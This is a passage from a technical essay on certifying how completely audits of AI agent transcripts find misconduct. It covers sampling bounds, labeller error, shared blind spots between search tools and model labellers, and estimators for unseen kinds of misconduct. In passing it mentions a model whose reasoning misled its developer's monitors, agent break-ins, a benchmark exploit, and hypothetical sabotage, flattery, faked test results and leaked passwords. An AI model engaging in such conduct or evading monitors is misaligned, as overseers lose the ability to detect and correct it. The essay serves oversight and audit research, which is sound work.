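The guarantee falls because in the worst case all the misses have low scores, and the auditors now check fewer low-scoring cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stratified audit that calculates a separate bound for each group and adds the results. It remains valid however the auditors divide their labels, but it splits the permitted error between the groups. If the labels and the permitted error were both split evenly, the half-and-half design would guarantee only about 62%.

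Score-based sampling can nevertheless improve an estimate a great deal. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, estimated how many hate crimes were among the 1.46 million reports that Swedish police filed in 2022. Only about 0.4% of police reports concern hate crimes. They trained a classifier on reports from earlier years, then used importance sampling, in which the chance of drawing a report is proportional to the classifier's score. To correct for the uneven chances, they weighted each hate crime they found:

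estimated total = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Here n is the number of draws, πᵢ is the chance of picking report i on any one draw, and yᵢ is 1 for a hate crime and 0 otherwise. The 200 labels gave an estimated total of 6,051 hate crimes, with a 95% interval from 4,955 to 7,147. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 labels for the same standard error. The police had flagged 2,695 confirmed hate crimes, so the estimated recall of their flags was about 45%.

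This is a large saving, but the classifier was trained on about 49,000 confirmed hate crimes. Auditors who have just discovered a new kind of misconduct will have far fewer examples. Waldetoft and colleagues say that the method offers no gain without a good classifier.

It also does not protect against the worst case. In a separate check, they drew 200 reports, again favouring high scores, from the 1,458,798 that neither the police nor the classifier had flagged, and found no hate crimes. Even if those 200 had been a simple random sample, the pool could have held up to about 21,700 hate crimes at 95% confidence, several times the estimated total for the whole country.

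Because of the weights, finding a single low-scoring miss can greatly raise the estimate. In the third design in the table, each instance found among the low scorers would add about 700 to the estimated number of misses, compared with about seven for one found among the high scorers. Waldetoft and colleagues saw this effect when they simulated 10,000 samples from a set of reports whose labels they already knew. The estimates were right on average and varied much less than those from random sampling, but a few were far too high because the sample included a hate crime that the classifier had scored near zero.

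Stratified sampling had the opposite problem, a standard error that they warn is probably too small. They labelled 100 of the 2022 reports that the classifier had marked as hate crimes and 100 that it had not, and found 60 hate crimes in the first group and none in the second. The resulting estimate was 4,618, with a standard error of only 263, because a sample with no hate crimes added nothing to the calculated error.

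*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) adapts importance sampling to even rarer categories, with one relevant item per million or more, and updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive. In experiments, the method had a lower average error than existing ones for the same number of labels. A low average error is useful for estimating how many instances remain, but it does not limit the error in a particular corpus where the scores are misleading.

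Auditors can report a best estimate of recall next to the guaranteed minimum by keeping the random sample for the guarantee and labelling a few hundred more examples chosen by score.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use scores. It combines a model's predictions for every item with a correction from a labelled random sample, because uncorrected predictions can mislead. In every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports, confidence intervals that treated predictions as true labels missed the correct value.

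For the share of unflagged transcripts that are instances, the basic estimate is

average prediction over the pool + average of (label − prediction) over the sample.

The second term removes any overall bias in the predictions. Suppose the search missed 100 instances, and a model marks exactly those 100 transcripts in the pool. A random sample of 12,900 transcripts would typically contain about 1.3 of them, but this one happens to contain three. Each sampled transcript represents 76, so the sample alone gives an estimate of 228 misses. The predictions match every label in the sample, so the correction is zero and the combined estimate is the correct 100.

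Now suppose the pool also holds 120 instances that the model did not mark. The sample would contain none of them about a fifth of the time. In those cases, the estimate would still be 100, and its standard error would be zero because labels and predictions never differed in the sample. The auditors would report a recall of 90% with no margin of error, although it is really about 80%. The exact bound avoids this problem because it does not use the predictions.

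A refined version multiplies the predictions by a factor, λ, so that poor predictions count for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as one from labels alone. But analysts usually have to estimate λ from the labels, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make the estimate worse when there are few labels. For normally distributed data, the predictions improve the estimate only if their correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for n = 20 labels. The paper also finds that using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the estimate tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

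In the extreme case of a clean audit sample, every label is zero, so the labels have no measurable correlation with the predictions and the formula sets λ to zero. The method then estimates that the search missed nothing, with no uncertainty.

*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) presents a newer version that uses the probabilities a model assigns to every possible label instead of a single best guess. But its confidence intervals still rely on an approximation that becomes accurate as the labelled sample grows. When the behaviour is rare, even 12,900 labels may include only one or two instances, too few for the approximation to be accurate.

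Prediction-powered inference is also unlikely to save an audit many labels. If a model marks 100 unflagged transcripts as likely instances before the search is final, the auditors should read them and add them to the flagged set. The remaining transcripts are those the model marks as unlikely instances, and its predictions for them may be almost identical. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), uninformative predictions leave the number of labels needed unchanged.

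### The protocol in order

Auditors can use these results to run a valid audit if they carry out the steps in the right order. An outside evaluator should hold the records and draw the sample.

1. Define the behaviour, the corpus and the unit of counting. The four break-in incidents were seven transcripts, so recall could differ depending on which the auditors count. They also set the recall target and the confidence level. Any new kind of behaviour that a concept tool reveals has to enter the definition at this stage.

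2. Freeze the search. The developer gives the evaluator the exact version of the tool, its concepts and its cutoff, along with a rule for choosing the sample size. The rule might be to draw the smallest sample that would certify 80% recall if it contained at most one instance. The plan also says how many rounds the audit may have and how much error each may use.

3. Flag the transcripts by running the frozen search over the whole corpus, and record the size of each pool. If the software fails to process a transcript, it belongs in the unflagged pool, where the sample can reach it.

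4. Review every flagged transcript. The number of confirmed instances determines the sample size under the rule from the second step, so the evaluator can calculate it now without having seen any certification labels. If the flagged set is too large to read in full, the two-pool method can supply a weaker guarantee.

5. Sample the unflagged pool at random and label the sample blind. The evaluator mixes in some flagged transcripts, as in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol.

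6. Report the result whatever it is. The report gives the definition, the size of both pools, the confirmed instances, the sample size, the hits, the guaranteed recall and any earlier failed rounds. If the auditors planned for a clean sample of 12,900 and found one instance, they report 71%.

Developers should be careful about promising a recall figure in advance. Lewis and colleagues note that courts have punished parties in lawsuits for missing their stated targets.

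### Labelling by language models

Auditors could cut the cost by having a language model do the labelling. At the price Tamkin and colleagues reported for processing chats with Clio, a model could read all 980,000 unflagged transcripts for less than $500, which might seem to remove the need for sampling.

Using a model to read every transcript in the unflagged pool is another search, and the auditors still have to sample the transcripts it doesn't flag.

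A model reader is most useful before the freeze. Suppose the search missed 100 instances, and a model that reads the whole pool catches 70 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts. Reviewers then read about 9,900 more transcripts and confirm 970 instances in total. The certification sample shrinks only from 12,900 to about 11,900, but the chance that it contains no missed instances rises from 27% to 69%. A model with fewer false alarms would give the same result with much less human reading.

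Using a model instead of people to label the certification sample is riskier, because any instance it overlooks there raises the guaranteed recall. The risk is greatest when the labeller tends to miss the same instances as the search, as it might if both rely on similar models. If both accepted the kind of Mythos 5 reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitors, they would miss the same transcripts, and the labeller could find no instances even in a sample of 12,900 that contained some.

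## What labelling errors do to a recall guarantee

The recall guarantees described so far hold only if every label in the certification sample is correct. Human and language-model labellers both miss some instances of the behaviour and mark some ordinary transcripts by mistake. When the behaviour is rare, a small error rate can matter more than the sample size.

### How often TREC's labellers were wrong

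In 2009, law students, other volunteers and professional review firms labelled the samples for the TREC Legal Track. Teams could appeal any label to the Topic Authority, the lawyer with the final say on relevance. Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* that teams appealed 2,976 of the 49,285 labels, and that 89% of the appeals succeeded. Hedin and colleagues report that at least 70% of each team's appeals on each topic succeeded, and that more than half of these sets of appeals had a success rate over 90%. In five of the seven topics, no team agreed with the labellers on more than half of the documents that either had marked relevant.

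One labeller marked 64% of a batch relevant, while the other batches on that topic averaged 9%. Many of the documents marked relevant concerned other topics, such as football, so the labeller may have been marking documents relevant to any of the seven requests. The organisers discarded the batch. The remaining sample was still random because they had assigned messages to batches at random.

Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned labels and found that the Topic Authority was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. Only about 5% were arguable, although the two had expected most of the disagreements to be over borderline documents. In one case, a contract lawyer had marked an email irrelevant to a request about destroying documents, even though its author planned to be "shredding 'till 11am".

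The Topic Authorities were not fully consistent either. Grossman, who had been one of them, reconsidered ten of her own disputed rulings without seeing her original decisions. She clearly repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable. These were the hardest cases, so her other rulings were probably more stable.

Since teams appealed only about 5% of the labels, Grossman and Cormack infer that roughly 95% were correct. But labellers can be this accurate overall and still miss most of the relevant documents. On the topic about destroying documents, the first labellers marked 105 documents relevant and 7,024 irrelevant. Appeals changed 50 labels from relevant to irrelevant and 169 from irrelevant to relevant, which left 224 relevant documents. The first labellers had found 55 of these, or 25%, even though 97% of their labels stood. Across all seven topics, they had found 78% of the documents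 that ended up marked relevant.

Even these figures may be too high, because an error that nobody appealed still counts as a correct label. On Topic 206, about Enron's dealings with financial analysts, one team made no appeals and the other made few, and Hedin and colleagues declared the results unreliable. Teams also had no reason to appeal an "irrelevant" label on a message that none of them had selected, since a successful appeal would have lowered their recall. Relevant messages mislabelled "irrelevant" were therefore most likely to stay uncorrected in the unflagged pool, where a recall guarantee depends most on accurate labels.

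*Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (Webber, Oard and colleagues, 2010) proposed that an authority recheck a random sample of labels so that the organisers could estimate the error rates and adjust for them. The 2010 track rechecked some labels that nobody had appealed, and Cormack and colleagues report that the Topic Authorities overturned four of 110 "irrelevant" labels on messages that no team had selected.

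That is under 4%, but each topic had about 400,000 or more such messages. On the topic about oil and gas drilling, two of the 20 rechecked labels were wrong. If the same 10% error rate held for all "irrelevant" labels across that stratum, the estimate missed about 40,000 relevant messages, more than twice the official total of 18,973 for the whole collection. Twenty labels are too few to establish this, since the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 32%. But even at the low end, the official total would be about 5,000 too low. The organisers corrected only the labels they had rechecked and did not apply the error rate to the others.

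### False alarms and overlooked instances

Labelling irrelevant documents as relevant can make a good search appear to have low recall. In another part of the 2009 track, Hedin and colleagues had a topic from an earlier year labelled again on the tobacco documents. The estimated number of relevant documents rose from 95 with the old labels to 26,404 with the new ones, and the estimated recall of the same keyword query fell from 89% to 2%. Most of the increase came from three documents, each of which represented about 8,000 others. The organisers read all three and concluded that they were probably irrelevant. Three different people had labelled them, so one careless labeller could not explain the result.

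The same thing can happen in the audit from the previous section, where reviewers confirmed 900 instances and the search left 980,000 transcripts unflagged. If labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of ordinary transcripts as instances, they would find about 980 false misses in the whole unflagged pool, or about 13 in a sample of 12,900. Even if the search had missed nothing, the auditors could then guarantee a recall of only about 36%, instead of 80%. The chance that the sample would contain no false misses is about one in 400,000.

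These errors weaken the guarantee but do not make it false, and they take little work to fix, because someone can reread the 13 marked transcripts. The 2010 track shows how much rereading can help. On a topic about lobbying, the first labellers marked 40 messages as relevant in a sample of 2,750 that no team had selected. After adjudication, only seven were relevant. If the other final labels had stayed the same, counting the extra 33 as relevant would have lowered the best team's estimated recall from 80% to about 57%.

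Overlooked instances are more dangerous because they raise the guaranteed recall and are hidden among thousands of transcripts that labellers have marked as ordinary. If labellers catch 70% of true instances (a sensitivity of 70%), a clean sample shows only that the pool holds few instances that labellers would catch, so the auditors have to divide their limit on misses by about 0.7. The table applies this correction to two clean samples.

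| Labellers' sensitivity | Most misses, 3,000 labels | Guaranteed recall | Most misses, 12,900 labels | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 976 | 48% | 225 | 80% |
| 90% | 1,085 | 45% | 250 | 78% |
| 70% | 1,395 | 39% | 320 | 74% |
| 25% | 3,900 | 19% | 900 | 50% |

At 70% sensitivity, the auditors would need about 18,400 clean labels instead of 12,900 to guarantee 80% recall. The last row uses the sensitivity of TREC's first labellers on the topic about destroying documents.

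The table assumes that reviewers made no mistakes in the flagged set. If they also caught only 70% of the instances there, the 900 they confirmed came from about 1,286, and they dismissed the other 386. Those 386 are also misses, even though the search flagged them, and adding them to the 320 possible misses in the unflagged pool lowers the 74% to about 56%. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, similarly points out that the recall estimate in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol would ignore reviewers' own mistakes if the protocol didn't sample documents they had already marked.

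### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the true share of instances in the pool, s the labellers' sensitivity and f the share of ordinary transcripts they wrongly mark. The share they mark in total, q, is on average

q = sp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

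The formula fails when s equals f, because the labellers are then equally likely to mark an ordinary transcript and a real instance, so their labels contain no information. It also gives a negative number of instances whenever q is smaller than f. In an audit for rare behaviour, a more common problem is that q and f are both tiny and nearly equal, so a small error in either changes the answer greatly.

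The next table shows the estimated number of misses among the 980,000 transcripts, given a sample of 12,900 and a sensitivity of 70%.

| Transcripts marked in the sample | If f is 0.08% | If f is 0.10% | If f is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 183 | −98 | −378 |
| 16 | 617 | 337 | 57 |
| 20 | 1,052 | 772 | 491 |

Chance alone could easily change the number of marked transcripts from 16 to 12 or 20. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.10% to within 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditors would need to test the labellers on about 96,000 transcripts known to be ordinary, over seven times the size of the certification sample.

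It is easier to have an expert reread every marked transcript and remove the false alarms. If the expert catches them all, f becomes zero and the formula reduces to p = q/s. The expert may also reject some real instances, so s must then describe the sensitivity of the whole process, including the expert's review. The result is still only an estimate, and to get a guarantee, auditors need an upper bound on the instances that labellers would catch and a lower bound on their sensitivity.

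### Getting better labels

Having two people label each transcript exposes some errors. In 2010, review firms labelled 2,769 messages twice, and the two labels agreed 91% of the time. But of the 502 messages marked relevant at least once, only 253 (50%) were marked relevant both times. Two independent labellers would produce the same overlap if each caught 67% of the relevant messages and raised no false alarms. The real share caught could have been higher, because false alarms also reduce the overlap, or lower, because labellers who overlook the same messages appear to agree.

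How auditors combine labels also affects how many instances they catch. Two labellers who each independently catch 70% of instances will together catch 91% if a mark from either one sends a transcript to an expert. Requiring marks from two out of three such labellers, as in a majority vote, catches only 78%. Majority voting suits an estimate in which false alarms and missed instances matter about equally. For a recall guarantee, auditors should prefer extra false alarms, which an expert can remove, to missed instances.

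Two labellers can agree and still be wrong. In 2010, the Topic Authorities reconsidered 120 messages on which both labels agreed and nobody had appealed, and overturned nine. They overturned 86 of the 167 on which the labels conflicted. A random recheck should therefore include some transcripts that both labellers called ordinary.

Adjudicators should also work without knowing the earlier labels. In 2009, adjudicators saw each team's written argument for changing a label. In 2010, they saw no arguments, did not know the first label and could not tell which messages a team had appealed. The share of successful appeals fell to 38%, and Cormack and colleagues do not settle why. The arguments may have swayed the 2009 adjudicators, but they may also have drawn attention to passages that the 2010 adjudicators overlooked. Teams may also have appealed weaker cases once they no longer had to write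 an argument.

An auditor could keep the advantages of both methods by having someone other than the adjudicator mark the passages worth reading in long agent runs, in ordinary transcripts as well as suspected instances. The adjudicator would see the marked passages but not the earlier labels or the reason for selecting the transcript.

A written definition helps labellers apply one standard and lets an outsider check their decisions. It should include examples that qualify and examples that don't, such as an agent that cancels a stranger's order and one that only looks it up. But most of the errors that Grossman and Cormack found were clear violations of guidelines the labellers already had, so better wording would not have prevented them. Labellers' standards can also drift. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, in *Relatively Relevant*, investigated how an assessor's judgements shift over time,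 beyond random inconsistency. If the evaluator changes the definition partway through, labellers should relabel the earlier transcripts.

Finally, auditors can measure labellers' sensitivity by hiding known instances among the transcripts to be labelled. If they plant 100 and the labellers catch 90, sensitivity is at least 82%, allowing a 2.5% chance of error. If the labellers then find no other instances in the 12,900 sampled transcripts, the pool holds at most 278 instances that they would catch, again with a 2.5% chance of error. Dividing 278 by 0.82 gives a limit of about 340 misses, so the auditors can guarantee about 73% recall at 95% confidence. This is lower than the earlier 80% guarantee because it no longer assumes perfect labels.

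This calculation is valid only if labellers catch the instances the search missed at least as often as they catch the planted ones. That may not be true if the evaluator takes the planted instances from the flagged set, because instances the search could find may also be easier for labellers to catch.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label far more transcripts than people can, and it can read each one separately, so their order need not affect how it judges them. But it can misread misconduct in the text it is given, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the benchmark exploit and Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5's reasoning, though neither case provides an error rate.

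A high rate of agreement with human labels would not rule out such errors. In the 2010 dual labelling, the topic about oil spills had the highest overall agreement, at 96%, and the lowest overlap on relevant messages, at 31%. Most of the agreement was on messages unrelated to oil spills. Similarly, if a sample of 12,900 transcripts contains one break-in, a model that marks every transcript as ordinary agrees with perfect labels more than 99.99% of the time. Auditors who use a model as a labeller need separate figures for its sensitivity and false-alarm rate, measured on the behaviour and the kind of transcript they are auditing.

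An expert could check some of the model's "ordinary" labels, but without an assumption about the model's sensitivity, the auditors can rely only on the labels the expert checked. Suppose the model marks all 12,900 sampled transcripts as ordinary, and an expert reads a random 1,000 of them and agrees each time. The auditors then have only 1,000 reliable labels, so the pool could still hold about 2,930 misses, and guaranteed recall would be under 24%.

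Running the same model twice is also a weak form of dual labelling. The second run may catch random errors, but if the model applies the wrong criteria to a type of conduct, it will probably do so again. A different model or a human labeller is more likely to make different mistakes.

### When the search and the labeller share blind spots

A labeller's average sensitivity can hide the errors that matter most, which are those on instances the search missed. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 instances, the search finds 900, and a labeller would recognise the same 900. The labeller's overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity in the unflagged pool is zero because it would recognise none of the 100 instances there. Every sample from that pool will appear to contain no instances, and a larger sample will make the auditors more confident that the search missed nothing.

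Partial overlap between the instances the search misses and those the labeller misses is enough to invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the search finds 900 of 1,800 instances, so its true recall is 50%. A random sample of 12,900 unflagged transcripts will contain about 12 of the missed instances. The labeller caught 90 of 100 planted instances, but those came from the flagged set. It catches only 10% of the kind that the search missed, so it will mark about one of the 12.

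In about 31% of such audits, the labeller will mark none, and the auditors will report a guaranteed recall of 73% after correcting for the measured sensitivity. If we include the audits in which it marks a few, the reported guarantee will exceed the true recall about 97% of the time, though the procedure is supposed to fail at most 5% of the time. If the labeller had really caught 90% of the missed instances, it would have marked none in only about 2 of every 100,000 audits.

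Concept tools and model labellers could miss the same cases for several reasons. A tool that searches summaries can miss an action that a summary leaves out, and a labeller that reads the same summaries cannot recover it. If the tool's concepts come from one model and a related model does the labelling, both may describe the conduct in the same innocent terms. Auditors can also cause this by basing the labeller's instructions on the concepts they have discovered, because the labeller then looks for the versions of the behaviour that the tool already finds.

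To reduce the risk, the evaluator should give labellers the full transcript and the written definition, and withhold the tool's scores and explanations. Some of the planted instances should come from outside the search, such as user complaints, security logs or incidents staff found by accident. Anthropic's fourth break-in, which its July search missed, would test a labeller better than the three that the search found. Auditors could also rewrite known instances to keep the conduct but change the agent's justification for it.

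These tests can reveal a shared blind spot, but they cannot give a lower bound on sensitivity for kinds of conduct absent from the test set. People who read the raw transcripts are a better check on a model-based search, although TREC's labellers show that people need checking too. If auditors can get only a few thousand careful human labels, they should base the guarantee on those and report the weaker figure.

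## Finding most instances and finding every kind

Even with perfect labels, a recall guarantee counts every instance equally, so it can be correct when the search has missed an entire kind of misconduct. In the audit of 1,000,000 transcripts, reviewers confirmed 900 instances. Suppose the auditors' definition covered flattery, where the model praises poor work to please the user, and sabotage, where it damages the work on purpose.

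| Kind | Instances | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Sabotage | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

If a random sample of 12,900 unflagged transcripts contained no sabotage, the auditors would correctly certify at least 80% recall.

Auditors may still care more about the second row. A developer learns almost nothing from the 900th flattering answer, while one act of sabotage would reveal a problem that nobody knew about. Most auditors would prefer a search that found 450 flattering answers and 90 acts of sabotage, even though its recall would be only 54%.

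If overall recall is R and one kind makes up a share s of all instances, recall for that kind is at least 1 − (1 − R)/s. With 90% overall recall, a kind that makes up half of all instances must have at least 80% recall, and one that makes up a fifth must have at least 50%. For a kind that makes up a tenth or less, the minimum is zero.

### Recall across the facets of a topic

Lawyers have worried about the same problem, because a classifier that learns from the documents already found may keep returning similar ones. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested continuous active learning, the form of TAR in which the software keeps retraining during the review. In simulated reviews of a topic with several facets, or subtopics, the method efficiently reached high recall on each one. They concluded that a review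 can reach high overall recall without neglecting identifiable categories of documents.

One possible reason is that reviewers eventually run out of documents from the most common facet. The top-ranked documents left are then more likely to belong to other facets, and labelling the first document from a new facet helps the classifier find more of them. This would not help reviewers find sabotage if it had nothing in common with the flattery they had already labelled.

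Grossman and colleagues reported a similar result from the 2016 Total Recall Track. Assessors sorted the relevant Florida emails into 348 folders, about ten per topic, and average recall over the folders was close to average recall over the topics. Recall was slightly higher for documents that assessors had marked as important. But average recall over the folders could be 95% even if a search missed 17 of them completely and found everything in the others. Facets missing from the answer key had no folders, so the average did not include them.

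In *Is there something I'm missing?*, Roitblat (2020) went further and argued that a search with about 80% recall can be complete when measured by topics. He took 1,676 social media statements that researchers had labelled as microaggressions and sorted them into 100 topics by their words, using a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation. A classifier then found 1,358 of the statements, or 81%, which covered all 100 topics. The 318 it missed covered 93 of the same topics.

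At least 939 of the 1,358 statements were training examples that Roitblat had drawn at random, which made it easier to cover every topic. He therefore repeated the test with continuous active learning, which does not choose examples at random, and again found all 100 topics at 81% recall. This is fair evidence that neither classifier systematically excluded a topic. But Roitblat chose the number of topics himself, and they averaged about 17 statements each. A kind with only two or three statements could easily have been grouped into a larger topic with similar vocabulary.

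Roitblat had argued the same point from a mathematical model in an earlier paper, which put the chance of missing a particular fact at 2.6%. Buchanan, Forrest and Webber (2019) had already objected in *FOMO and eDiscovery* that, with 100 such facts, the chance of missing at least one is 93%.

Buchanan and colleagues also objected that directed searches favour facts already seen. In their simulation, 300 facts ranged from very common to very rare, and reviewers who drew relevant documents at random typically needed about 10,500 to see every fact. They then made each fact more likely to appear again every time the search found it. With the same number of documents, the typical search missed 70 of the 300 facts. They chose the strength of this bias arbitrarily, so the result shows how such a bias could hide rare facts but doesn't measure how many a real search would miss.

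Topics based on words can also hide differences in meaning. Buchanan and colleagues cite an email, which lawyers used in a dozen or more trials, in which a Merck executive called the warning label proposed by US regulators for the painkiller Vioxx "ugly cubed". They think a text classifier would have ranked the email low. Similarly, an act of sabotage described as routine maintenance could be assigned to the same topic as real maintenance.

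### What a guarantee for each kind costs

Auditors can certify each kind separately using one random sample, provided labellers record each instance's kind. The guarantee for a kind depends on how many instances of that kind the search found. For example, if the 900 confirmed instances were split evenly among ten kinds, the guarantee for each kind would depend on its 90 instances.

| What the auditors certify at 80% recall | Clean labels needed |
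|---|---|
| All 900 instances together | 12,900 |
| One kind, named in advance | 120,000 |
| All ten kinds at once | 202,000 |

The last figure is higher because the auditors split the permitted 5% error among the ten guarantees, which leaves 0.5% for each.

Sampling before the search doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Cormack and Grossman's Target rule requires ten randomly sampled relevant documents to guarantee 70% recall, which takes about 1,000 labels when 1% of a collection is relevant. In the example corpus, only 0.01% of transcripts contain sabotage, so finding ten would take about 100,000 labels. To certify recall for ten kinds together, auditors would need to sample 15 instances of each.

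If the search found no sabotage, a sample cannot guarantee any recall for it, and the auditors can only put an upper bound on the number of instances missed. A developer with a limited budget could name one or two severe kinds in advance and certify only those separately.

The auditors have to define the kinds before they see the certification labels. Suppose the search found 900 of 1,200 flattering answers, a recall of 75%, and the sample of 12,900 answers contains four of the misses, about a poem, a diet, a wedding speech and a tax return. The auditors then declare flattery on each of these subjects a separate kind. The sample now contains no misses from the remaining flattery, which seems to guarantee at least 80% recall for it. If few other answers concern those four subjects, its true recall is still about 75%. Auditors who can redefine kinds this way can make any search pass, so they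 need a fresh sample to certify a kind they discovered in the first one.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species live in an area when they have caught only some of them. These methods could also estimate how many kinds of misconduct are missing from an auditor's list. Auditors could draw transcripts at random until they have, say, 40 instances of misconduct, then sort these by kind.

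| Kind | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 20 |
| Inventing a source | 9 |
| Ignoring an instruction | 3 |
| Hiding an error | 2 |
| Deleting files without permission | 2 |
| Sabotage | 1 |
| Leaking a password | 1 |
| Faking a test result | 1 |
| Submitting a false tip | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimator uses the share of observations that belong to kinds seen exactly once to estimate the share of instances that belong to unseen kinds. Here that is 4 out of 40, so about 10% of all instances in the corpus probably belong to kinds missing from the table. The reasoning is that if we remove one of the 40 instances at random, the chance that the other 39 contain nothing of its kind is 4 in 40, and the chance that the next draw is a new kind should be about the same. The estimate does not show how many kinds make up that 10%.

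Anne Chao's estimator addresses the number of kinds. If f₁ kinds appear once and f₂ appear twice, the estimated number of unseen kinds is

f₀ = f₁² ÷ (2f₂).

Here that gives 16 ÷ 4 = 4 unseen kinds, or 13 kinds in total. If most kinds have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared at all.

The formula comes from treating the number of times each kind appears as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare events. If kind i appears λᵢ times on average, the expected numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are

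Σ e^(−λᵢ), Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½ Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most twice the product of the first and third sums. The expected number of unseen kinds is therefore at least f₁²/(2f₂), using the expected values of f₁ and f₂. This bound is exact when all kinds are equally common. Otherwise, Chao's formula tends to underestimate the number of unseen kinds.

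The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few observations. Chao's formula gives a 95% interval of 10 to 38 kinds in total. If the auditors drew one more instance and it was a second act of sabotage, the estimated number of unseen kinds would fall from 4 to 1.5.

Both estimators assume that auditors draw instances at random, which takes many labels when instances are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 40 instances takes about 40,000 labels. Using the flagged set instead can hide missing kinds. In the opening example, that set contains one kind of misconduct seen 900 times and none seen once, so both estimates of what is missing would be zero, although a tenth of the instances are acts of sabotage. Following up a new find has a similar effect. If auditors find one leaked password and then search for others like it, a kind seen once becomes a kind seen several times. The estimates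 of what is missing then fall, even if the auditors are no closer to finding other kinds.

The categories must also stay the same, because regrouping the same 40 transcripts changes both estimates. If the auditors merged the four kinds seen once into two broader ones, each seen twice, both estimates would drop to zero. If they instead split the nine invented sources into nine kinds, such as fake court cases and fake medical trials, Good–Turing would give 33% and Chao's formula would give 42 unseen kinds.

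### A stopping rule based on Chao's estimator

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to estimate how many relevant documents, rather than kinds, a review has yet to find. Five automated searchers suggest documents to one human reviewer. Four are classifiers of different types and one picks at random. If a searcher suggests a document the reviewer has already labelled, the software gives the searcher that label without asking the reviewer again. It can therefore count how many of the five have found each relevant document.

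In one example, 120 of the collection's 2,481 documents were relevant. After 500 decisions, the reviewer had found 92 of them. Of these 92, 40 had been found by only one searcher, 33 by exactly two, 17 by three and 2 by four. The estimated number of relevant documents was 92 + 40²/(2 × 33), or about 116, with a 95% interval from 103 to 145.

The cautious version of the stopping rule divides the number found by the upper end of the interval. In the example, this gives an estimated recall of 63%, when the actual recall was 77%. Bron and colleagues simulated 2,820 reviews over 94 collections with a target of 95%. When the cautious rule stopped the review, recall averaged 95.9% and reviewers had read an average of 40% of the documents, but only 70% of the reviews reached the target. When the rule used the best estimate instead of the upper end, recall averaged 84% and only 10% of the reviews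 reached the target.

The cautious rule missed its target in 30% of reviews despite using a 95% interval, so it does not provide a recall guarantee. This may be partly because the software checked the rule after every ten decisions, which introduces sequential bias. The four classifiers may also miss the same documents. They all use the same word-frequency data, so a document with unusual wording may be hard for all of them to find, although Bron and colleagues argue that they search independently because each learns from its own set of labels. Chao's formula allows for some documents being harder to find than others, but then it gives only a lower limit on the total.

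### Features and clusters as a list of kinds

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs because they list concepts that nobody specified. For that purpose, the right concept only has to appear somewhere on the list. Auditors could also use this list, which exists before anyone looks at a sample, to count kinds, but only if each kind had exactly one entry. Three known problems with SAEs make that unlikely.

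In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) describes a small SAE with a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger SAE with three. Similarly, a small SAE might have one feature for flattery, while a larger one might have separate features for flattery about poems, code and business plans. The number of kinds would then depend on the size of the SAE, and splitting could inflate Chao's estimate as it did for the invented sources.

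Feature absorption leaves gaps in what a seemingly general feature detects. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, so a specific feature may activate in place of a general one. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to mark words beginning with a certain letter but stayed inactive on some of them because more specific features activated instead. A "deception" feature could likewise stay inactive when a model lies about deleted files, if another feature covers lies about files. Auditors who counted deception by the "deception" feature alone would miss these cases. Peng and colleagues mention newer SAE designs intended to reduce absorption.

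The list also changes from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same model and data, but with different random starting weights, learned different features. For one large SAE on Llama 3 8B, runs shared only about 30% of their features. Auditors can pool the concepts from several SAEs to cover more. They could also apply Chao's formula to the number of concepts that only one or two of the SAEs found, but splitting would inflate the estimate, and any behaviour too rare for all the SAEs to pick up would lower it.

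Cluster maps have no place for an unknown kind, because k-means puts every transcript into one of a preset number of clusters. The map also depends on which transcripts go into it, since auditors often cannot process them all. *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis* (Rangreji, Zhong and Field, 2026) reports that little research has examined how that choice affects the results. It compares seven ways of selecting documents, from random selection to combined search methods, across four text-analysis tools.

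Auditors can still use features and clusters to help write their list of kinds. If they add an entry for "any other misconduct" and freeze the list, they can test it on a random sample of instances. One instance under "other" proves that the list is incomplete. If 40 random instances all fit the named kinds, auditors can be 95% confident that at most about 7% of all instances in the corpus fit none of them. With 300 instances, the limit is 1%. This test works only if labellers can recognise misconduct of a kind not named on the list.

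## Do concept tools find what simpler methods miss?

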